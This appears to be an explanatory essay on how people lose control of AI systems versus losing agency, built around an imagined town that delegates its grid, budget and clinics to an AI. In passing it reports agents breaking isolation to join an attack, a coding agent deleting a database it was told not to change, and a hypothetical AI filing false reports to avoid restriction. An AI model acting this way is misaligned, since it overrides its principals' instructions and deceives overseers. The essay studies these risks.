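# Loss of control and loss of agency: what people can still decide when AI systems hold decisive influence

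## What loss of control and loss of agency mean

Loss of control and loss of agency are two ways people can stop shaping what happens to them as AI systems take on more decisions, and either can happen without the other. In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Agency is the ability to form one's own aims, choose between real options for one's own reasons, and make a difference by acting.

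A passenger on a train cannot steer it, but she chose her destination for her own reasons and can get off at the next stop. She has no control over the train but keeps her agency. A constitutional monarch can have control on paper without agency. No bill becomes law without the royal signature, so the monarch could formally block any bill, but ministers decide what the laws say and the monarch always signs them.

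Control can also mean more than controlling a machine. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry. In this sense, the passenger controls her journey but not the train, and controlling an AI system is only one way people might get what they want. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can put their goals out of reach. They split control into four aspects, starting with the ability to set goals at all. Policy documents mostly use the narrower sense, which is also the usual one in the phrase "loss of control".

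### A town that delegates

A town council might delegate its budget, power grid and clinics to an AI system. The system would draft the budget and pay the bills, match electricity supply to demand second by second, and decide which patients the clinics see first. Delegation means letting another party decide or act on one's behalf while keeping the right to withdraw that permission. The council would keep this right, since a majority vote would end the arrangement. But it could still lose the power to revoke, which is the practical ability to take the authority back, for example if no one in the town still knew how to run the grid.

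A handover goes further than delegation. It is the deliberate transfer of authority over society's direction to AI systems, and in some versions the transfer is permanent. AI company leaders argued about handovers in public in November 2026.

The town's system is an AI agent, which makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It need not be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose varying degrees of control to far less capable systems.

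Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people concerned want or value. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They argue that a system that robustly pursues its developer's objectives will stay controllable, but that a system with the wrong objectives might also stay controllable if the safety measures around it are good enough. Their argument concerns alignment with the developer, though, and if an outside company built the town's system, it could match the company's intentions perfectly and still serve the town badly. It could also serve the town so well that the council saw no reason to keep checking it, in which case good alignment would contribute to the loss of agency.

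The town is imaginary, but current systems can do long stretches of work alone. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour. Agents have also escaped the limits their developers set. METR's August 2026 "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." covered an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

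### The official definitions

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It requires them to assess four "systemic risks": loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The English text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible origins it lists, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal, all concern the model's traits or behaviour, and the list does not include people simply ceasing to pay attention.

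The other standard definition comes from a series of international reviews chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its wording has changed between editions. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), loss of control meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) replaced "no clear path" with the condition that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

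Three months before the change, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Loss of Control Playbook* whether the 2025 wording covered cases in which people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great expense. The 2026 wording does cover such cases. This seems an improvement, because few real situations are strictly irreversible, and a government facing a ruinous recovery would hardly care that it was possible in principle.

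The European definition is still much broader than the international one. Stix and colleagues point out that it arguably covers incidents that have already happened, such as when a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That incident meets the Code's test because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it does not meet the international test because control was easy to regain. The Hugging Face attack also meets only the Code's test. OpenAI failed to direct its agents reliably, but the episode ended and outside investigators could study it afterwards.

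Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their cost in dollars. They sorted outcomes into three degrees. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain and causes less than about $1.4 billion in harm, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

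Economic damage is a workable measure for a blackout or a pandemic, but it would miss the monarch's problem. If the town grew richer every year while its council decided less and less, the measure would show no harm. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment outside their scope because its nature is uncertain. Disempowerment here means a large loss of people's ability to shape what happens to them, whether or not anyone took that ability from them.

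### Active and passive loss

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system undermines human control, for instance by hiding information about its actions or making itself hard to shut down. It may do so because someone designed or instructed it to, or because it is misaligned. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop exercising meaningful oversight. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to check, or people may trust the system so much that they see no point in checking. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

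Active loss would occur if the town's system started filing false reports about the grid because it found that honest ones led the council to restrict the system. Passive loss can happen without any fault in the system, through steps that are each reasonable when the council takes them. In the first year, the councillors read the whole draft budget and amend a dozen lines. Their amendments turn out slightly worse than the original, so the next year they amend only three. By the fifth year, they approve the budget without discussion, and the accountant who could have explained it has retired.

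Passive loss also requires much less of the technology than active loss does. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe, active scenarios. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The third condition is nearly enough by itself for passive loss. Bengio and colleagues describe the setting by how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The town's setting rates high on all three measures, because the AI is connected to the power grid, has direct access to the switches, and has authority to spend public money.

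The definitions differ on whether passive loss counts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "passively ceding control". Bengio and colleagues exclude passive loss in a footnote and refer readers to a separate section on human autonomy. They describe autonomy there as a capacity for self-rule, which includes agency, the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. So the 2026 edition treats loss of control as a malfunction of AI and loss of agency as a systemic risk, with passive loss somewhere between them. Yet its new wording fits passive loss rather well. If a town would need three years and a new staff to take back its grid from an AI system, regaining control is extremely costly even if the system never resisted anyone.

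The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control, in a scheme that Uuk and colleagues adopt in part. The types range from explicit control, where the system follows orders literally, to delegated control, where it acts on its estimate of what people would approve of, without waiting for commands. The scheme suggests that handing over all decisions in this way counts as loss of control from the first day. That seems too early for the town. While the council can still inspect the system's decisions and replace it within a tolerable time, it has delegated a great deal without losing control. Control depends on the power to revoke the delegation, which can erode long after the vote to delegate.

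Whether a loss of control is active or passive does not determine how fast it happens. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "decisive" loss, which is quick and overt, from an "accumulative" one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers the loss. An active loss could be slow, if a system undermined oversight over many years, and a passive loss could be fast, if a council handed over its grid in one night during a storm and never took it back.

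It is unclear which kind is more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology judges in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. The best structured review of the evidence can neither confirm nor refute this. In that review, Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and is based on systems available up to mid-2025. The review also left out passive and delegated loss. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had already noted that passive loss had received particularly little study.

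### Decisive influence

A party has decisive influence when its choice always or nearly always settles the outcome, whatever the others choose. A shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes has it at every meeting that decides by simple majority. The other shareholders still vote, and they are often on the winning side, but only when the majority holder votes the same way.

The town's AI system could reach this position in two ways. It might run the grid so completely that no council vote could change what the grid does. Or the council might still be able to overrule the system but almost never do so, so that year after year the town does what the system chooses. An observer who read only the council's minutes could not tell which had happened until the council tried to overrule the system.

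In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a related term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world. Decisive influence can be limited to a single town or budget, and its holder may have gained it without seeking it or defeating anyone. The outcomes can be good or bad. An AI system with decisive influence over the clinics might run them better than the council did.

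### A short history of the second worry

The fear that people might lose their say without any machine rebelling is about as old as the fear of rebellion. "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, is mostly remembered among researchers for a warning about alignment: people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. Wiener also argued that machines act so much faster than people that human control may be useless in practice, because by the time anyone understands what is happening, it is too late to intervene. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what people have put into it. This is a fair answer to the fear of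 rebellion but a much weaker answer to Wiener's argument about speed, which doesn't depend on the machine having a will.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is mainly about alignment, and Chin and colleagues summarise it that way. Near the end, however, Russell describes a problem that would remain even if alignment succeeded, which he calls enfeeblement. Civilisation has lasted because each generation learned how to run it from the one before. If machines can run it instead, people lose the practical reason to learn and may come to depend on systems they no longer understand. Russell thought the remedy would have to be cultural, because better engineering would only make the machines easier to rely on.

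In the same year, the AI researcher Paul Christiano published an essay, "What failure looks like", that describes both worries. In its first half, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, and a company can raise its reported profits without making anything useful. As such targets drive more of the economy and government, people gradually find it harder to steer society toward what they care about, and they lose control without any single decisive moment. In the second half, some AI systems start to seek influence for its own sake and behave well until a crisis lets them stop. The first half is close to what the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss, and the second to active loss. Researchers have since developed the first scenario under the name "gradual disempowerment".

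## The parts of control and the parts of agency

Control and agency each have several parts, and an AI system can damage one part without damaging the others. The two words are therefore too broad to describe exactly what people lose in the scenario in the first half of Christiano's essay.

### Setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues' definition of control covers only plausibly attainable goals, so failing to travel faster than light is not a loss of control. It also excludes outcomes that happen whatever people do, so people who want the sun to rise get what they want without controlling it. The definition sets no fixed threshold for how reliably people must reach their goals. An engineer may want equipment to run 95 per cent of the time, while a traveller wants to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

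The definition separates the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to reach the goal. An entity can be a person, a company, a loose community such as the field of mathematics, or an AI agent whose behaviour is goal-directed enough. Whether there is control therefore depends on whose goals we consider, and at what level. If a lorry driver steals the goods he was supposed to deliver, he is in control but his employer is not. If he skids off the road, he has lost control of the lorry, but the company can send another one and still deliver on time.

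Of the four aspects of control, goal setting is the closest to agency. It includes replacing goals that no longer make sense. A deadlocked parliament or a patient in a coma has lost the ability to set goals, at least for a while. Others can set goals but cannot change them. A tourist who refuses to take another route when the road to the airport is closed misses the flight and loses the whole holiday. An organisation can get stuck in a similar way if it buys an expensive AI system built around one set of goals and later finds that changing them costs too much. For instance, the town's council might ask for the cheapest possible electricity and then find that it cares more about avoiding blackouts in the poorest streets.

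Control also needs a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which each round begins by sensing what the last intervention changed. Any step can fail while the others work. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had recognised that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, but managers decided to launch. A driver whose brakes fail can see the danger and decide to stop, but cannot stop the car. Sensing failures are often much less visible than these. A bus company that plans its routes using data on its timetable app's users will hardly notice its elderly passengers. If the town's council learns about the grid only from the AI system's reports, it relies on the system for sensing, and could deliberate carefully and act promptly on false information.

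The aspect that Chin and colleagues call requisite variety is, roughly, having enough different responses, and enough strength and speed, to handle whatever happens. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A house may be cold in a blizzard because its boiler is too small, or because the boiler is large enough but the owner has capped its output to save fuel. In 2014, the Swiss air force flew only during office hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours.

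Organisations can reduce their own variety by adopting AI. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its human staff. Klarna sharply slowed its hiring and lost much of its ability to handle unusual cases. Service then got much worse, especially in those cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire.

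The last aspect is goal alignment, which here means that the parts of an organisation work towards the goals of the whole and not against each other. One manager may keep dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output. Two booksellers on Amazon once used pricing methods that reacted to each other until a book cost more than $23 million. AI systems can also be misaligned parts, as when Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the company's policy ruled out.

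Alignment and variety often conflict. A delivery company that dictates every turn gets obedient drivers who cannot cope with a closed road. The town would face the same trade-off with its AI system. Detailed rules would make the system more predictable and easier to direct, but less able to deal with an unexpected storm. So more control over the system could reduce control over the electricity supply, which is what residents care about.

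The four aspects overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. The Challenger disaster resulted from a bad decision, but the seals also lacked the capacity to work in cold weather, and NASA's goal of frequent launches conflicted with its goal of safe ones. The list is therefore more useful for finding weak points in advance than for classifying accidents afterwards.

### Twelve disturbances and three responses

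Requisite variety has an exact form, which comes from the psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Ashby treated regulation as a game played on a table. One player picks a disturbance, which is a row. The regulator sees that choice and picks a response, which is a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. His smallest example has three of each:

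| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | y | x | z |
| Disturbance 2 | x | z | y |
| Disturbance 3 | z | y | x |

A regulator can always get outcome x by answering disturbance 1 with B, disturbance 2 with A and disturbance 3 with C. It could get y or z just as easily.

Suppose that a grid operator faces 12 kinds of disturbance with only 3 responses. Suppose, as Ashby did, that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so at most 3 disturbances can end in the same outcome. The 12 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, whatever the operator chooses. If only one outcome is acceptable, such as a steady voltage, at least 9 of the 12 disturbances will end in something else. The operator would need at least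 12 responses to hold the voltage steady every time.

Even the minimum number of outcomes may not be achievable. Ashby's larger example has nine disturbances and three responses, which gives a minimum of three outcomes, but the best choice of responses in that table still leaves five. Control requires enough responses, and they also have to suit the disturbances.

The law is often written with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Measured in bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Here the minimum is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3, or about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, which again means four outcomes. Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety". Because the law concerns the possible arrangements of a table, it sets a mathematical limit that no invention can get round.

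The table can change. If each response produced the same outcome for two different disturbances, one outcome could cover six disturbances, and the minimum number of outcomes would fall from four to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary of the principle, calls this buffering and subtracts it as a separate term. A large battery would buffer the town by absorbing small dips in supply before anyone had to respond.

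The law also applies to human oversight. A council that can only accept or reject each proposal from its AI system has two responses, so under Ashby's condition it can at best halve the variety of the results. Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was that of one man. Hitler's orders still had enormous effects because millions of people carried them out.

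Ashby's own account of control allows for this, because it separates the regulator, which deals with disturbances, from the controller, who chooses the target. If the regulator is perfect and obeys, the controller can ask for one outcome today and another tomorrow, and get each without knowing what disturbances occurred. This is the best argument for delegating the town's grid. The council could name the outcome it wanted and leave thousands of adjustments a minute to a system with far more possible responses than any human team. This would give the council more control than it had before, provided the system obeys. But to check whether the system obeys, the council must do some regulating of its own, and Ashby's law then applies to the council again.

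### Losing control when nobody gains it

Requisite variety also explains how people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Their range of responses can shrink, as at Klarna, or the disturbances they must respond to can multiply. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts, which can face a flood of AI-generated evidence that takes almost no effort to fake and a great deal to check. Scientific journals have the same trouble with mass-produced papers. Editors have more to deal with than they can handle, but the programs that write the papers do not gain control of the journals.

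Accidents can also cause people to lose control. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent deleted and rewrote part of the company's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon and its customers lost some control during the outage, but the agent gained none. Such losses can also be widespread. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market for businesses that build on large language models. A fault at one of them could prevent many otherwise unrelated organisations from achieving their goals at the same time.

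People can also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling an AI system. A delivery company sets rules and bonuses that make drivers want to arrive on time, and it keeps spare lorries. Similarly, even if the town could not inspect or alter its supplier's AI system, it could pay only for hours of steady supply, keep a second supplier under contract, and maintain switches that its own staff can throw. The town would already have lost part of its control under the European Union's definition, which mentions the ability to modify a model. It would have lost very little under Chin and colleagues' definition, because the lights would stay on and the town could keep them on if the system failed.

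This works only up to a point. Bonuses influence drivers because drivers want money and cannot easily get it elsewhere, and the shepherd can control the dog because the dog is weaker. Neither method would work on an AI system that did not need the town's payments or could disable the town's spare equipment. Chin and colleagues accept that some hypothetical systems could undermine oversight so completely that strengthening human institutions would not help. Their wider sense of control is a good guide to today's failures and to many future ones, but the narrow sense still matters whenever the AI system is strong enough to decide whether people's other arrangements survive.

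### The parts of agency

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide agency into seven capacities. An agent represents its surroundings and its options, has goals, forms expectations about what each option would bring, and decides. It plans and monitors itself over time, and it learns when results differ from what it expected. The seventh capacity is autonomy, the exercise of the other six more or less without outside control. Agents can have each capacity to a different degree, so each agent has a profile rather than a place on a single scale. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when the floor gets dusty counts as an agent, but it has these capacities only to a low degree. People can also reflect on themselves and regulate their actions by norms, which lets them act for reasons they accept as their own.

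The seven capacities support one another. Chai and Railton argue that acting is a way of learning, because the result of an action can contradict the expectation behind it. A council that leaves every action to its AI system no longer makes predictions and sees them fail, so it has less and less on which to base its next decision.

People rarely act alone, however. In "Social Cognitive Theory: An Agentic Perspective" (2001), the psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished three kinds of agency. In direct agency, people bring about results themselves, as when a resident repairs her own generator. In proxy agency, they get someone with more skill, power or time to act for them, as when a council has the AI system run the grid. In collective agency, they combine their efforts to get what none of them could get alone, as when a neighbourhood organises to win back its night bus.

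By this account, delegating to AI can be a good way of exercising agency. People already delegate to doctors, lawyers and elected representatives, and having to do everything themselves would not give them more agency. Bandura also noted that people who rely on proxies may not develop their own abilities, and that their security then depends on the competence, power and goodwill of others. An AI proxy could serve individuals well and still weaken collective agency. For example, if residents each have an assistant that argues with the bus company for them, they may all get better refunds but never meet to demand a better timetable.

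In "Well-being, Agency and Freedom" (1985), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished effective power from control, which gives a way to tell when help from others preserves a person's freedom. Someone has effective power when outcomes follow her wishes, whoever carries them out. She has control, in Sen's sense, when she carries them out herself. This is much narrower than Chin and colleagues' control, which does not require anyone to act directly, so we can call Sen's version hands-on control to avoid confusion. The town's residents gave up hands-on control of electricity long before AI, when they stopped making their own, and few of them would want it back.

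Sen later used the example of public measures against malaria, which give people the healthy lives they would choose, although most of those people had no hand in the work. Sen counted this as an increase in their freedom, but it is less clearly an exercise of agency. The campaign would probably have gone ahead whatever any one resident wanted, so for that resident the result was, in Chin and colleagues' terms, a foregone conclusion. The same doubt applies to an AI system that gives people what they want. Their wishes have some influence if the system would have acted differently had they wanted something else, but not if it follows its own plan and the plan happens to suit them.

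Sen also separated agency from well-being. People's agency concerns whatever they value and have reason to pursue, and much of that has nothing to do with how well their own lives go. A nurse who chooses a hard post in a poor district may end up more tired and less well paid, and still achieve what she set out to do. If the AI system ran the clinics better than the council ever had, residents would be healthier even if they no longer had a say.

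### Three kinds of disempowerment

"Disempowerment" can refer to the loss of different parts of control and agency. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from two familiar notions of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do. Power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions. Gaining illegitimate power over others always takes something from them, but someone can gain power to do things without taking anything from others. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and influential while making everyone else more capable. People therefore do not necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it.

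Bales divides disempowerment into domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. They remove different things:

| Kind | What people lose | What they may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | The freedom to choose for their own reasons, without an illegitimate power directing them | Food, income and many of their skills |
| Incapacitation | The means to build a decent daily life, and so to reach their goals | Their own aims, and freedom from direct orders |
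| Disenfranchisement | Collective agency over the course of civilisation | Control and agency in daily life |

Domination requires illegitimate power. A basketball coach decides who plays where and how the team trains, but the coach does not dominate the players, because they consent and the decisions are for their benefit. Bales mostly considers power that AI systems use. The philosopher Philip Pettit has a stricter account, on which even an unused power to interfere can dominate people, and this raises separate questions about freedom. In Bales's sense, an AI system might dominate people mainly by employing them. Their wages could still let them build good lives outside work, so people can be dominated without being incapacitated.

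Incapacitation can happen without domination. An AI system that took most of a region's land, energy and water would leave people unable to feed themselves without giving them any orders. In terms of control, they would still set goals but would lose the variety of actions needed to reach them. Bales notes that this could happen even if people were neither useful nor threatening to the system. Active domination is harder to explain in that case, because a system has a reason to command people only if it is strong enough to do so but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and is unsure whether it exists.

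To illustrate disenfranchisement, Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilisation. People could still live well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what happened. On a smaller scale, the town's residents might run their households and clubs as they liked while an AI system made every decision about what sort of town it would become. Bales largely leaves open whether such a life lacks something important, which is a question about values.

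Bales assumes that AI systems seize power and do not care about human flourishing, and asks what would follow. The most radical outcomes also require systems whose goals are vast in scale and never satisfied, and Bales finds the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. But the three kinds of loss do not depend on how they come about. A town could disenfranchise itself by delegating one decision after another to a well-meaning system.

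The table leaves out one part of agency, which is forming one's own aims. An AI system might shape people's aims until they suited the system. Bales mentions this possibility in a footnote and says that it is not disenfranchisement but raises similar issues. It does not fit easily under the other two headings either. People whose aims had been changed in this way could still have plenty of resources, receive no orders and vote on everything.

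### Four versions of the town

The town could keep both control and agency, lose either one, or lose both. Control here has Chin and colleagues' wider sense.

In the town that keeps both, residents argue for a month about whether the clinics should see children first, knowing that the elderly will wait longer. The council decides they should, and the AI system rearranges the appointments. When the system's draft budget drops the night bus, the council restores it and accepts a higher electricity price to do so. The town's engineers can read the grid's records and sometimes find mistakes. The system still makes nearly all of the town's decisions by number, but the council's wishes determine the ones it cares about, and the council could tell if that changed.

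In the town with control but no agency, the system proposes a list of goals every January and the council adopts it. The goals are attainable, the vote is valid, and by December the town has reached nearly all of them. The vote also affects what happens, because the system would have pursued any other list that the council passed. The lack of agency becomes visible only when one considers a different proposal, which the council would have adopted just as readily. The councillors have no aims of their own for the vote to express, and they don't compare alternatives. Like the constitutional monarch, they approve whatever is put to them, but unlike the monarch, they don't recognize that the proposals are someone else's.

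In the town with agency but little control, nobody has taken over. Free AI tools have made it easy to write benefit claims and planning objections, many of them false, and the town's small office receives thousands a week. The council debates what to do and decides to handle families' claims first, because children suffer most from delay. Those families get their money, but nearly everything else goes wrong. The office misses its legal deadlines, the budget fails, and the new school is two years late. The councillors have aims, choose between real options for their own reasons, and make a difference, but they cannot count on achieving what they set out to do.

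In the town with neither control nor agency, the AI system chooses the goals and carries them out, and a council vote changes nothing. The engineers left years ago. Residents learn about decisions from notices on their phones. They are not necessarily poor or unhappy, since well-being is separate from control and agency, and the clinics may be excellent. But if the clinics got worse, the residents could do nothing about it, and they would have no practised way of deciding what they wanted done.

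An inspector who looked only at results would rank these towns incorrectly. The first two could have identical budgets, clinics and voting records, and to tell them apart the inspector would need to know what would have happened if the council had wanted something else, or if the system had proposed something else. The inspector would rank the overwhelmed town last, although its people exercise more agency than those in the town that rubber-stamps its goals.

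### Is the distinction only verbal?

Chin and colleagues treat goal setting as part of control, and forming one's own aims is part of agency. "Loss of agency" might therefore just be another name for a failure in one part of control. If so, the town that rubber-stamps its goals has lost control after all, and there are three kinds of town, or perhaps two.

The objection is partly right. A patient in a coma loses control and agency together, for the same reason. There is also little difference between losing agency and losing control in simple cases, such as when a robot vacuum cleaner's battery dies.

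Chin and colleagues distinguish being in control generally from being in control of a particular goal. They use a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control generally if it sets its own goals and finds systems for them, and the function always returns "yes". It is in control of a particular goal if g is fixed and it has some system for which the function returns "yes". This second kind of control doesn't require the ability to choose goals, and Chin and colleagues note that one can stay in control of a goal that is no longer desirable. Much discussion of controlling AI concerns this kind, where someone has already fixed the objective and the question is whether the system will meet it.

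Even the general kind of control requires less than agency does. Chin and colleagues use "goal" in a functional sense, so observers can attribute goals to a company or a field of research from its behaviour. Their definition doesn't require the entity to have reasons of its own, and they say an entity can have control whether or not its goals are good. By that standard, a council that approves whatever list it receives has set its goals.

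They could reply that goals form a hierarchy, with an entity's ideals at the top, and that the entity loses control when its lower goals stop serving the higher ones. They describe organisations that adopt AI-generated strategies and drift away from their real values without any single decision being clearly wrong. If the rubber-stamping council were drifting like this, they could say it was losing control. But this reply depends on a gap between the goals and the values. If the system's list happened to match the residents' values perfectly, there would be no gap, and the council would still be choosing nothing. The goals and ideals could also match for a much more worrying reason, which is that years of the system's advice had reshaped the residents' ideals as well.

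People can also have agency without control, because control requires reliable success and agency does not. Chin and colleagues describe a job seeker who keeps applying for posts far beyond his qualifications as partly losing the ability to set goals. That is often fair, but people also take on long shots knowingly because the cause is worth it to them. A town that tries to save its last factory against poor odds may have little control over the result and still clearly exercise agency by trying.

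Someone could define "control" broadly enough to include reasons, ideals and attempts that are unlikely to succeed. The theory of control would then need a different description for each of the four towns, which would restore the same distinction in different terms. The distinction would still matter in practice because the towns need different remedies. The overwhelmed office needs more staff and a faster way of checking claims. A reliable off switch would help a town whose system had stopped following instructions, but it would do little for a council that could not think of a reason to use it.

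## How a person loses agency while still giving the orders

Every Monday, the town council member responsible for the town's clinics tells the AI system what she wants done that week, and the system does it. She can direct it, change its instructions and switch it off, so by the European definition she has lost no control. She can still lose agency if she stops reading what she approves, forgets how to do the work herself, sees only some of the options, or comes to want whatever the system suggests.

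### Approval becomes routine

Suppose the system sends the councillor 200 proposals a month, and two of them contain a serious mistake. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes more than 33 hours, and 198 of the checks find nothing. It would be sensible for her to start skimming. But once she skims, she misses most of the mistakes, so she has even less evidence that careful reading was worth the time. After a year she would sign almost anything that arrived in the usual format. Her signature would still have legal force, but the outcome would hardly depend on her judgement.

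Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of deference in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models rated the conversations. Over 95 per cent of their ratings came within one level of a human rater's, but this is a lenient test because the scale had only four levels.

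The ratings included how far users handed over actions that express what they care about, such as writing a message to a partner. When users did this to a moderate or severe degree, Claude most often wrote the whole message. Users seldom pushed back, and they answered with something like "perfect" and came back for the next one. Some conversations about romance ran to over 100 exchanges and included instructions on which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying.

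Severe cases turned up in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 5,500 had signs that a user had actually acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report regrets. On the other hand, someone who types "perfect" may have thought hard first, which a transcript doesn't record.

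### Skill decays

The councillor can take a decision back from an AI system only if she, or someone she can call on, still knows how to make it. The best measurements of whether people keep such skills come from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

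Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors used an AI tool on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

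The AI tool may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the season or the mix of patients could explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. Zhou also describes a way the tool could have caused the fall. In another study, doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when the tool was on, and this habit might persist when it is off.

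A more recent trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
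| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool. Their rate in the last period still looks higher than in the first, but the difference disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last periods had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, which estimated an odds ratio of 0.69, although the two studies used different tools and measures.

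The Norwegian trial deserves more weight because it was larger and planned in advance. One weakness is that three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The two results could both be right, because the Polish doctors kept switching between days with the tool and days without it, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it for months and had time to recover from any early dip. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, also describes the evidence as reassuring.

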